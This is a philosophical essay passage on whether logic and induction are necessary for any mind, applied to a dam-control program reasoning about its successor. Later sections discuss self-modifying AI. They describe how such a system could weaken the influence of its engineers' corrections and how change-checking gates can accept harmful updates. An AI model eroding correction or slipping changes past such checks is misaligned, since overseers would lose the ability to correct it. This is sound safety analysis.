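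This shows that for each argument there could be a mind that resists it, but not that one mind could resist every argument. If the engineer reversed every signal of acceptance and every part of the system that reads them, −3 volts would become that mind's way of accepting things. If the engineer reversed only the signals, the system would probably stop working. A mind that resists a single argument is also compatible with most of the views on which logic is necessary for thought, since those views allow lapses.

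### The Tortoise and Achilles

People who think that some minds would reject modus ponens often cite a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise considers a short argument from Euclid:

1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
2. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
3. Therefore, those two sides are equal to each other.

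The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept the conclusion. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this but still does not accept the conclusion. It points out that it would also have to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion is true. Achilles adds that premise too, and then needs another. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps and have millions more to go.

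The dialogue shows that accepting a rule of inference is different from accepting another premise. A reasoner must at some point move from premises to a conclusion, and adding more premises cannot replace that step. So A would achieve nothing by writing modus ponens into B's stored facts unless B's program already drew conclusions from stored facts.

Garancini (2024), in *Experiment-driven rationalism*, says that Carroll confuses two kinds of circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises, and rule-circular if it uses a rule to prove that the same rule is valid. Achilles goes wrong by needlessly turning the rule into a premise. But a justification of modus ponens that avoids this mistake will still eventually be rule-circular, and so will not persuade anyone who doubts the rule. Some philosophers reply that such a justification can explain to someone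 who already accepts the rule why it is valid.

Carroll's dialogue is weaker evidence that a mind could do without modus ponens. The Tortoise refuses to accept one conclusion but reasons well about everything else. It sees that each new premise is another "if" statement, and that someone who didn't accept that premise could still reject the conclusion. A creature that never used modus ponens could hardly have kept the argument going.

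Living philosophers are a better test. Garancini mentions some who argue that modus ponens fails in certain cases, that A and B do not always imply "A and B", or that some contradictions are true. They are not confused, so a thinker can clearly reject a standard law. But they defend their views with ordinary informal reasoning that they expect opponents to accept. Their example shows that a reasoner can make limited changes to the rules while relying on much of the rest.

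Garancini thinks that human thought has limits and that experiments are the best way to find them. He points to FOXP2, the first gene that scientists linked to language, because people with mutations in it have serious difficulty speaking and understanding speech. Genetic limits like this would not apply to B, which has no genes.

### Learning from experience in reverse

Rules for predicting from past cases are easier to change than the rules of deduction. A common one is Laplace's rule of succession, which suits a reasoner that begins by treating every possible rate of success as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of

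**(s + 1) / (n + 2).**

A counter-inductive reasoner treats what has happened often as less likely to happen again. We can obtain one by exchanging successes and failures in the formula:

**(n − s + 1) / (n + 2).**

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a barrel from which someone has drawn four red balls and one white one. By Laplace's rule, the next ball is red with probability 5/7. A mind with different initial beliefs could conclude 2/7, as the inverted formula does, without breaking the laws of probability. That answer would be correct if the barrel started with six balls of each colour and nobody put any back, because two of the remaining seven would be red. A fully counter-inductive reasoner is strange because it reasons this way about everything, including things that do not run out.

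Such a reasoner can also apply its rule to its own record. The table shows how likely each rule makes it that a method will work next time:

| The method's record | Laplace's rule | Inverted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 8 | 1/10 | 9/10 |
| 4 successes in 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 8 successes in 8 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

Suppose A uses Laplace's rule to predict whether the lake will rise after a storm, and B uses the inverted rule. Over eight storms, A is right every time and B is wrong every time. A then gives its own method a 9/10 chance of working next time. B also gives its own method 9/10, and gives A's only 1/10. In Yudkowsky's version of the joke, such a mind defends its method by saying that it has never worked before.

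One important difference between A and B is how success affects their confidence in their rules. A's confidence in Laplace's rule rises when the rule works and falls when it does not. In a forum discussion, a participant imagined a counter-inductive gambler at a roulette wheel rigged so that he always wins. By his own rule, each win makes his method less likely to work next time, so he should lose faith in it. A reasoner that judges its method this way will keep the inverted rule only as long as the rule fails. To us this is a strong reason to prefer A, but it gives B no reason to change, because B regards a run of successes as a bad sign.

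### Methods that recommend themselves

David Lewis studied this kind of self-approval in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly one believes things, and we can use such a method to estimate how accurate inductive methods are. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compares choosing a method to choosing a consumer magazine when the magazines also review each other, since their rankings are no help until you have decided which magazine to believe.

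An immodest method, one that rates no rival above itself, can still be worthless. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether it was reliable and saw the answer "Yes". But if a method does rate a rival more highly, anyone who trusts the method should follow its advice and switch to that rival. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but does not by itself make a method trustworthy.

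He hoped to find out how many methods the requirement would exclude, and tested it on a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When there are two possible outcomes, each method in the family adds λ imaginary cases to the real ones, half of each kind, and gives the next success a probability of

**(s + λ/2) / (n + λ).**

If λ is 2, the method is Laplace's rule. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns, and if λ is infinite, it never learns at all. If λ is 0, then after a single storm in which the lake rose, the method assigns probability 1 to the lake rising in the next storm.

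Using a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, Lewis proved that on any given evidence exactly one method in the family is immodest. But when all the observed cases are alike, that method has λ equal to 0, and Lewis thought it would be unreasonable to adopt it. He preferred to blame the measure of accuracy rather than give up the requirement. Stephen Spielman then proposed that a method's estimate should ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Lewis (1974) reports in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that this change makes every method in the family immodest on any evidence, so the requirement excludes none of them.

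A calculation shows how a method can pass so easily. Suppose a method gives a 70 per cent chance that the lake will rise, and we measure its error as the square of the difference between its probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the lake rises and 0 if it does not. The method's expected error, calculated from its own probabilities, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A rival method that gave 50 per cent would have an expected error of 0.25, and so would one that gave 90 per cent. Whatever probability a method gives, that probability has the lowest expected error when we use it to do the calculation. This holds for the inverted rule too, since the calculation does not depend on the method's record.

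Lewis thought a method needed more than self-approval, and said that immodest methods must be compared on other grounds. The inverted rule would fail that comparison because Carnap's conditions already exclude it, but B would have to accept those conditions first.

### Would such a system be a mind?

Forum critics of the argument from possible minds asked why there should be a counter-inductive mind for every inductive one. A defender replied with another way to construct the counter-inductive mind. Someone could take any mind that reasons by Laplace's rule and install a small frog, trained to kick a switch that reverses the mind's conclusion whenever it uses the rule. A second frog would reverse the effect of the first, so we can pair every mind of one kind with a mind of the other.

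The recipe shows that there are as many minds of one kind as of the other, but not that the two kinds are equally likely to arise. We can pair every whole number with a multiple of ten, yet only one in ten of the numbers up to a million is a multiple of ten. Evolution and engineers both favour minds that predict well. For A, however, the equal number of possible minds of each kind matters less than how easily its own work could go wrong, since a few misplaced characters in a program may be enough to turn Laplace's rule into the inverted one.

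Critics also objected that a counter-inductive mind could not function. If the lake has risen after each of eight storms, B will put the chance of a rise after the ninth at 1/10, leave the gates shut and flood the town. A mind that reasoned this way about everything would fail even sooner. Its memory and arithmetic have usually been right, so by its own rule it should expect them to be wrong this time, and it could hardly complete a calculation. Any counter-inductive mind that lasts must therefore reason normally about most things. This is a good argument against a mind that is counter-inductive throughout, but it does not exclude one that draws perverse conclusions about a single subject, such as storms.

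The remaining objection is that a system with such rules would not be a mind at all. One participant called this a dodge, because if we refuse to call anything a mind unless it accepts our arguments, then all minds trivially accept them. The objection is more than a definition only if it starts from a test for minds that does not mention the rules in question. Another participant suggested that a sane mind is one that tends to reach true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. Under that test, the claim that such a mind will use modus ponens is substantial. A third suggested counting anything effective enough to threaten us, but a flu virus passes that test and cannot learn mathematics.

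Cherniak's condition is also an independent test, since it is based on what a creature needs for its beliefs to explain its behaviour. It gives a reason to deny that a system that makes no useful inferences has beliefs. But it concerns deduction, and Cherniak leaves open whether a believer needs any ability to learn from past cases. A counter-inductive B could easily meet the condition. B would believe that the lake will stay low, infer that the gates can stay shut, and leave them shut.

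Even a successful argument of this kind has a limited result. *Are There Grounds of Logical Necessity?* (Bueno, 2023) discusses Barry Stroud's point that a law could be indispensable for thought without holding necessarily. B will also still control the gates even if it fails the test and we decline to call it a mind.

### Do language models think by association?

The question of whether a thinker must be rational also arises for existing machines. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think because thinkers are rational by nature, and ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational, since it does not respond correctly to its evidence. By "rational" they mean only that a thinker's inferences are correct in most cases, which allows for ordinary human mistakes.

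*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports that Stoljar and Zhang doubt ChatGPT's rationality because its evidence would concern statistical patterns in words, which do not support conclusions about the world. This is debatable, since people also learn where Paris is from words. Gottlieb and colleagues instead attack the claim that thinkers must be rational. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still accepts that the pupil made an inference. If incorrect inferences are inferences, and making inferences is thinking, then an irrational language model would be a thinker.

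They argue that this holds on several theories of inference. On one of them, a mind infers when it moves between thoughts because of their structure, following a formal rule that is part of its design. The rule doesn't have to be a good one. A mind could have a rule that lets it conclude "it is raining" from "if it rains, the lake rises" and "the lake is rising", although melting snow might be raising the lake. This describes a mind with other rules more precisely than the trapdoor does. Stoljar and Zhang could still reply that if none of a system's supposed inferences were correct, we would have no reason to call them inferences.

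Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, do so purely by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They therefore do not think the models are irrational, because associations do not respond to reasons and so are neither rational nor irrational. Someone who was sick after eating poisoned fish may feel nauseous at the smell of that fish for years, even if she knows that the poison was to blame. Extinction, in which she meets the smell repeatedly without being sick, can weaken the link, and so can counterconditioning, in which she comes to connect the smell with something pleasant.

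This suggests a test. If extinction and counterconditioning can change a step in thought directly, and reasons cannot, the step is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does:

- **Further training on text** resembles extinction. If a model always continues "sleep" with "furiously", it will stop after seeing enough text in which other words follow "sleep".
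- **Training on human ratings** resembles counterconditioning. If a model calls users' questions stupid, low scores will discourage it.
- **Changing a setting**, such as how randomly the model picks its words, does not act on any particular step in its thinking, so it tells us nothing.
- **Giving the model reasons in conversation** looks like rational persuasion, but they argue that it is not. A reason can guide a thinker only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, lie in its weights, the numerical values that training sets, and conversation leaves the weights unchanged.

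The last step is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that models seem to learn from a conversation, for example by working out from three pairs of numbers that y = 2x + 1 and applying this to a fourth, and that this does not look much like associative learning. They exclude it because the weights have not changed. But a person with severe amnesia, who will forget the conversation within an hour, can still follow an argument and change her mind during it. A model's calculations on the current text might likewise contain a temporary belief. The claim that beliefs must be in the weights therefore needs a stronger defence.

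They also set aside arguments from what models can do, such as playing chess or writing code. Human vision depends on a kind of inference about what is in front of the eyes, but the visual system performs it, and we do not say that the person reasons. A model's success at a task that requires inference might similarly come from a part of the model rather than from the model as a whole. The warning is fair but harder to apply when a model writes out an argument step by step and uses each step in the next.

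In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models produce text from learned associations. They say this text resembles abduction, or inference to a plausible explanation, because the models learned from human writing, which contains the structure of human reasoning.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a new version of Wason's task that separates rules about what people may or must do from rules that merely describe. Like people, the models did better with the first kind. They also made errors resembling matching bias, the human tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions. These errors do not settle whether models reason or only associate, because if they showed that a model only associates, they would show the same of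 most of Wason's participants.

If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, a mind could exist without any inference rules, good or bad. Another reasoner could not correct such a mind's mistakes by giving it reasons, and would have to retrain it.

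## What a shared logic would tell a reasoner about its successors

Suppose that some core of logic really is necessary for any mind. The dam program A might then reason about its successor B as follows:

1. Every mind reasons by the core rules of logic.
2. B will be a mind.
3. So B will reason by the core rules.
4. A reasons by them too, so B's reasoning will resemble A's.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but A needs grounds for both. Line 4 is useful only if the core rules settle much of what B will conclude.

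### Will the successor be a mind?

Every triangle must have three sides, but a carpenter can't infer from this that the frame he is about to make will be a triangle. If he adds a fourth side by mistake, he breaks no law of geometry and has just made a different shape. Similarly, line 1 does not prevent a programming error from removing modus ponens from B, and implies only that the result would not be a mind.

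If A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would stop B from being a mind, the necessity of logic does not reduce that chance. A could reduce it by studying B's code or testing B, but the best evidence that B is a mind would be that it draws sensible conclusions. Once A has that evidence, it already knows a good deal about how B reasons, so the argument adds little. The argument would add more if A could recognise a mind without looking at its inferences, but philosophers have not agreed on a way to do that.

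Line 1 also has weaker versions. In one, minds need to conform to logic only most of the time, so B could be a mind and still make the one mistake that floods the town. In another, thinking only has to be answerable to logic, so B could be a mind and reason badly every day.

### How little the core settles

Philosophers who believe in a core disagree about what it contains. According to Garancini, David Chalmers thinks that ideal thinkers would never disagree about logic. He suggests that they might all have to accept the rule that "A and B" follows from A and B taken separately. Mark Jago allows rational disagreement about logic, but holds that no rational agent would accept an explicit contradiction or deny that 0 is 0 and not 1. Both proposals exclude some of the competent philosophers who reject standard laws, and Jago's also excludes Hartry Field, who has argued that all mathematical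 sentences are false.

Garancini concludes that the limits of thought exclude no view we can understand, so any logic whose principles we can state lies within them. The core then contains so little that every logic anyone can describe includes it, and it cannot help A predict which of those logics B will use.

Even a much larger shared core would leave many questions open. Suppose A and B share all of textbook logic and probability theory. In an example adapted from Yudkowsky, an urn contains ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. A and B must say how likely the fourth is to be red.

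A believes that whoever filled the urn chose the colour of each ball separately, with a 1/4 chance of red each time. The probability of drawing three reds in a row is therefore 1/64, and the probability of four is 1/256. Dividing the second by the first gives 1/4, the probability that the fourth ball is red given that the first three were. A therefore learns nothing about the balls still in the urn from the ones already drawn.

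B starts by treating every number of red balls from 0 to 10 as equally likely, so every possible number of reds in the first k draws is also equally likely. The probability that all k are red is therefore 1/(k + 1), which is 1/4 for three draws and 1/5 for four. Dividing 1/5 by 1/4 gives the probability that the fourth ball is red after three reds, which is 4/5.

If the first nine balls were all red, A would still say 1/4 for the last one, while B would say 10/11. Each could check the other's logic and arithmetic and find no mistake, because they differ only in their priors. If they were predicting floods instead of red balls, B would prepare for one and A might not. So even if A knew that B would share all its logic, it could not tell whether B would answer 1/4 or 4/5.

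### What we must believe and what is true

Line 1 needs support, and many arguments for it are transcendental. Such arguments start from something nobody can deny, such as that we think, and conclude that whatever makes it possible must also hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* mentions Aristotle's proof of the principle of non-contradiction as a possible early example.

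P. F. Strawson used such an argument against sceptics who doubt that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them. He thought this doubt makes sense only within a way of thinking that takes lasting objects for granted, so the sceptics reject something their own doubt depends on. Barry Stroud objected that this shows at most that we must believe objects last, or that it must look to us as if they do. We could conclude that they do last if we added the principle that a claim is meaningful only if we can find out whether it is true, but that principle would defeat the sceptics without the rest of the argument.

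Stroud's objection applies to the argument from charity. If A can attribute beliefs to B only by treating B as mostly logical, then A must treat any program to which it attributes beliefs the same way, so A learns nothing about B in particular by doing so.

The objection is weaker if thinking consists in following logic. Thinkers must then be logical, whatever anyone believes about them, just as triangles must have three sides. But A would still need to know whether B really thinks or only appears to, which was the difficulty with line 2. A would also still not know whether the core rules lead to truth.

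In *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Williamson defends classical logic, the standard textbook system, but agrees that no sound transcendental argument supports it. He thinks we should judge it as we judge other scientific theories, and that it does well by that standard.

### Quine's view and Kripke's reply

If reasoning could never change a basic rule, A would have a different reason to expect B to have that rule, as long as B changed only by reasoning. W. V. Quine thought there were no such rules. In 1951 he claimed that "no statement is immune to revision" (quoted in Boghossian and Wright 2024, *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*), and he meant this to include the laws of logic. One proposal for simplifying quantum mechanics was to give up the law of excluded middle ("P or not P"), and Quine saw no difference in principle between such a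 change and replacing Ptolemy's astronomy with Kepler's.

Hilary Putnam later proposed another revision to classical logic, restricting its distributive law. Under this law, if gate one is open and either gate two or gate three is open, then either one and two are open or one and three are. Putnam argued that the law fails for some statements about quantum phenomena, and that restricting it would remove some of the puzzles of quantum mechanics. He eventually withdrew the proposal.

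In lectures in 1974, Saul Kripke objected that we cannot try out a logic as scientists try out a hypothesis, because we need logic to work out what a hypothesis implies. Romina Birman, who then published as Padró, developed his point into what she called the adoption problem. Her paper *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* describes adopting a rule in two phases. A person first accepts a logical principle and then, because of this, begins to infer in accordance with it.

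The main example is universal instantiation, the rule that leads from "all ravens are black" to "this raven is black". Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, present it as a conversation with a reasonable person who lacks the rule, whom Birman calls Harry. Harry believes that all ravens are black and that a closed box contains a raven, but he cannot say whether the raven in the box is black. We tell him that all universal statements imply each of their instances, and he believes us, but he still cannot say whether the raven is black.

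To use what we told him, Harry would have to reason that because *all* universal statements imply their instances, the statement about ravens does too. That step is itself a case of universal instantiation, so someone who does not already infer by the rule cannot adopt it by accepting a statement of it. Modus ponens raises the same difficulty because, as in Hale's argument, a reasoner needs a rule for "if" to work out what any rule permits.

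### How someone might acquire a basic rule

Boghossian and Wright find two gaps in this argument. First, it assumes that we follow a rule by inferring from it what to do. But a tennis player who has decided to come to the net after every first serve does not have to work out each time what his plan requires. If every inference depended on an earlier inference about what the rules allow, nobody could complete one. Second, the argument assumes that Harry must have the ability before he accepts the principle, although he might acquire both together.

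They replace it with an argument about meaning. Harry has some understanding of "all", but it does not include universal instantiation. The principle we offer him contains the word "all" or an equivalent, and he will understand that word in his existing way, so he cannot learn the new way from the principle. If his understanding already committed him to the rule, he would be discovering a commitment rather than adopting a rule. Hearing the principle might still cause him to understand "all" differently, but he would not have made that change by following the principle.

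In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) defend a view, inspired by Quine's, that inference is a skill. High jumpers learn the Fosbury Flop, a way of clearing the bar backwards, by following instructions and practising until the movements become automatic. Nobody acquires a skill merely by accepting the instructions, so Devitt and Roberts think it unreasonable to require that people acquire a logic that way.

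Devitt and Roberts first consider letting Harry train himself with the instruction "infer an instance from a universal statement you believe". They drop this idea because the instruction does not specify when to make the inference. If it did, it would be a general rule that he would have to apply to particular occasions. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Devitt and Roberts settle on a coach, who tells Harry what to infer and when until he can do it alone.

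Williamson points out that people can also pick up a way of reasoning by imitation, without deriving it from a description. He imagines a philosopher, Phil, who becomes convinced that verifying "P or Q" requires verifying P or verifying Q. Phil therefore stops trusting excluded middle, trains himself not to use it, and imitates the intuitionists, logicians who reject it. Williamson thinks Phil is making a bad mistake but does come to accept a different logic.

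Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the problem does not arise for the rules that matter when people consider revising logic. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Cohnitz and Nicolai hold that anyone who can speak a language and make basic inferences already knows how to fill in a pattern and reason with "if", and that this is enough to adopt any formal rule.

The replies make it plausible that people can come to reason by new rules. Defenders of the adoption problem can accept this, since their claim is that accepting a principle is not enough by itself to make someone reason by it.

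### Rewriting a rule directly

Devitt and Roberts accept that surgery or a bump on the head could change someone's rules, but they call this "boring" because the change would not be rational. For a computer program, though, a kind of surgery is the normal way to change the rules. Devitt and Roberts distinguish rules that a computer stores in a program from rules built into a machine, as in an old mechanical calculator. They think people's rules of inference are probably more like the calculator's, and so hard to change. A program, however, may be able to change its rules by editing a file.

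Suppose A has never used rule R. It adds R to a copy of itself, runs the copy on old flood records, finds that the copy predicts better, and then installs R in its own code. A avoids Harry's difficulty because it does not need to derive its new practice from a statement of R. The change can also be rational, just as it is rational to take a pill because trials show that it improves reasoning, rather than to swallow an unknown pill and rely on luck. How rational A's edit is depends on how good its tests are.

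A needs some logic even to plan its own rewriting. To act on the thought "if I install R, I will predict better", A must already be able to draw conclusions from "if" statements. A program without that ability could not plan the edit, although an engineer could make the edit for it.

Direct rewriting can delete modus ponens as easily as it can add R, and the adoption problem concerns only how a reasoner gains a rule. So even if Kripke is right, A has no assurance that B will keep A's current rules.

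### Can a rule give evidence against itself?

Boghossian and Wright argue that doubting a rule can undermine the reason for doubting it. Suppose A predicts that the lake will fall, and it rises. A suspects R, one of the rules it used to make the prediction. But A's evidence of a problem is a derivation showing that its theory and logic together conflict with the observation. If that derivation also depends on R, then doubting R gives A reason to doubt the evidence that made it suspect R.

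Joshua Schechter objects that we can accept such testimony. Suppose a witness says that he is unreliable. If he is reliable, we should believe him, which means he is unreliable. So he is unreliable either way, and R might be unsound for the same reason. Boghossian and Wright reply that the prediction also depended on A's sensor readings and its theory of the river. If R is sound, the fault lies in the readings or the theory, so it does not follow that R is unsound. This reply seems good as long as A has other assumptions that could be at fault.

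A can often avoid the difficulty by turning R into an axiom and reaching the same result with other rules. But to derive anything from an axiom, A needs modus ponens and some way of applying general statements to particular cases. A could restrict those two rules, but it would then apply the restricted versions without exception, as with McFetridge's restricted modus ponens. Boghossian and Wright conclude that some form of both rules will survive any amount of rational revision. They admit that this does not explain how we know the rules are sound.

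Devitt and Roberts use a comparison that Quine borrowed from Otto Neurath. Sailors can replace any plank of their boat at sea, but they have to stand on the other planks while they do it. Similarly, a reasoner can test one rule by using others. Devitt and Roberts doubt that this is always possible for the most basic rules. As an alternative, they suggest that a reasoner might justifiably replace such a rule if reasoning with the old rule and reasoning with the new one both favour the change.

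This would be a sensible test for A to apply to B's rules, but it relies on A's present rule. The counter-inductive rule recommends itself, so it would pass half the test and fail only because A's present rule does not recommend it. If A's present rule were the faulty one, the test could reject an improvement.

A can therefore expect B to keep applying general statements to particular cases and drawing conclusions from "if" statements, provided that B reasons well and changes its rules only by reasoning. But this doesn't tell A how B will answer the question about the urn, because someone who does both can answer either 1/4 or 4/5.

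### Should a reasoner want its successor to resemble it?

Williamson describes a child who notices that any number divided by itself is 1 and that 0 divided by any number is 0. The child then applies both rules to 0/0 and finds that 0 equals 1. The child restricts both rules, and after a while no longer feels tempted to apply them to 0/0. A child who insisted on keeping the original rules would have been worse at arithmetic. Williamson adds that people can also wrongly believe they are correcting a rule when they are replacing a good one with a bad one.

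Inductive rules offer more room for improvement. Devitt and Roberts argue that scientists have learned a great deal about how to learn over the past three centuries, and that students who study the better methods go on to use them. People also tend to ignore base rates (how common something is in general), but those who know about this mistake sometimes avoid it. If A ignored how rarely gates jam, it would think a jam 90 per cent likely instead of 8 per cent after one observation of the rising lake, and it should hope that B reasons differently.

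A wants B to differ from it wherever A is wrong, but A does not know where it is wrong. It can still ask that B remain open to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, require this of AI systems that modify themselves. They call such a system teachable if it can still learn from new information people give it, including corrections and new goals, after any series of changes it is allowed to make. In their view, a safe system must behave acceptably now and remain teachable.

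A system can lose this capacity without any wish to resist. Suppose B learns both from a reward for doing its task and from its engineers' corrections. If corrections tend to lower the reward, edits that weaken the corrections' influence will look like improvements. If each edit halves that influence, less than a thousandth of it will remain after ten edits, though B may still run the dam well.

Wang and colleagues argue that a system that keeps receiving updates may still not be correctable, because it may treat a correction as a special case. For instance, if the engineers tell B that a release of 450 cubic metres a second flooded the town on 3 May, B might learn only to avoid releasing that amount on 3 May, and keep the false river figure that caused the flood.

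Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small classification program, which they present only as a toy example. One version stopped training at a fixed limit, and another continued to 2.4 times that limit. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. When both received the same correction, the version with more training improved about 12 per cent less. This is weak evidence, because the difference was much smaller than the variation in the results, and neither version modified itself.

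They accept that keeping a system teachable may reduce its performance somewhat, and compare this to a driver keeping a safe braking distance. The reduction need not be large. In the urn example, no number of red balls will change A's prediction for the next ball. Suppose A instead gave B's assumption about how the urn was filled a 1 per cent chance, and its own 99 per cent. After five reds in a row, A would think B's assumption 63 per cent likely.

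Teachability also has a risk, because the teachers may be wrong. If B discovers the true river figure while its engineers still believe the false one, they could teach B the false one again. Wang and colleagues allow for correction by the environment as well as by people, so a teachable B could also learn from the river. But teachability does not determine how much weight B should give each source.

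A still wants B to stay the same in one way, by remaining open to correction through its own later changes. B could remove a rule that requires this, as it could any other safeguard, so something B cannot edit has to enforce the rule.

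## Checking changes from outside, and what tests of AI systems show

Engineers who want to enforce a rule that B cannot edit usually build a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a program before the change takes effect. With a good enough gate, A would not need to trust its later reasoning, because the gate would reject any rewrite that made things worse. A would have to trust the gate instead, so it matters what the gate can check and whether anything can change it.

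### Rewrites that come with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed the Gödel machine to rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary method for dealing with the world, which can be a poor one, and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, the rewards it should obtain and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The search continues until it finds a rewrite together with a proof that

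**expected reward from making this rewrite now > expected reward from keeping the present code.**

The right-hand side covers everything the present code might do later, including finding a better rewrite. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that the machine should not wait. Schmidhuber concludes that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is the best choice available. But a machine with the wrong river figure could have consistent axioms and still prove that a harmful rewrite was the best one available.

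The proof searcher is part of the code that the machine can rewrite, so this gate is not really outside the system. Schmidhuber suggests that a change that makes part of the searcher run twice as fast may be easy to justify without calculating the exact rewards. But a faster search is useful only if it leads to good rewrites, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving that in general.

The machine must also pass over any improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But people can often try the change and see what happens.

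Amin separates the gate from whoever proposes the change. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program, and nobody needs to trust it, because it must supply a proof that a small, independent checker accepts. Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A running program can replace the interpreter's rule for applying a function to numbers. One proposed change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The proof checker Lean accepts the accompanying proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. The gate refuses another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

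This policy guarantees that a change will not disturb what already works, but it would also block some repairs. Suppose A's program approves a release of 450 cubic metres a second because of the wrong river figure. A corrected program would give a different answer in a case that the old program handled, so the gate would refuse the correction. The engineers would need another policy and a way to change policies. Amin allows the system to change a gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up. The assurance about each gate therefore depends on the gate above it, however many levels there are.

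### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser and colleagues assume only that a gate is a computer program that always reaches a decision. Their simple scoring rule gives a program 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on one fixed input, and 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement if it raises the score. A gate is safe if it accepts only improvements, and over-cautious if it ever rejects one.

Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. Someone proposes to replace it with a program q, which works as follows:

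1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace the current program with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

The program q has to refer to its own code, which a standard technique allows, much as Gödel's technique lets a sentence refer to itself. Since the gate always reaches a decision, q always finishes. If the gate accepts q, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. The same construction works against every gate, so no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change.

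Several obvious ways to get around the result fail. One is to require only that the gate find some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. Moser and colleagues rule this out with a list made up of a program like q and copies of the current program. Adding randomness does not help either. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely decision. The result would be a gate that used no coins and was always right, and the theorem shows that no such gate exists. Hiding the gate's code may prevent an opponent from writing q, but q still exists, and an opponent can learn about the gate from its decisions. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, though this does not show that people would judge the changes correctly.

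Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects every change is safe and one that accepts every change misses no improvements. A gate that requires proofs is safe if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that a change raises the score may require proving that the current program runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

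Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying program that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This seems too strong for particular systems, since Amin's interpreter gained a new behaviour and kept its guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that a system restricted to changes with proofs has given up some of its generality, which is true, but engineers using such a system to control a dam may be happy to accept that loss.

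### What bounded testing recovers

Practical gates have deadlines, and Moser and colleagues show that these restore both guarantees, though only for a score that the gate can measure. The engineers fix how many proposals the gate will test, how long it will wait for each, and how many steps each proposed program may run. The gate tries them all and accepts one that beats the current program within those limits. It always finishes, accepts only a change that raises the measured score, and finds such a change if the proposals include one.

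The program q no longer causes trouble. It has to run the gate before it can do the opposite of what the gate decides, and the gate takes longer than the time limit for any one program. So q runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks. The true score counts the tasks that a program eventually gets right, and the measured score counts only those it gets right before the time limit. Moser and colleagues' construction then gives this chain of versions:

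| Version | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The gate detects the speedup but not the breakage, because the old version was too slow on the broken task to get credit for it. Nobody is trying to deceive the gate, and it works as its designers promised at every step. With a longer time limit, it would have rejected the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest quick tests for each update and longer ones from time to time. They leave open how much damage could build up between the longer tests if the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule.

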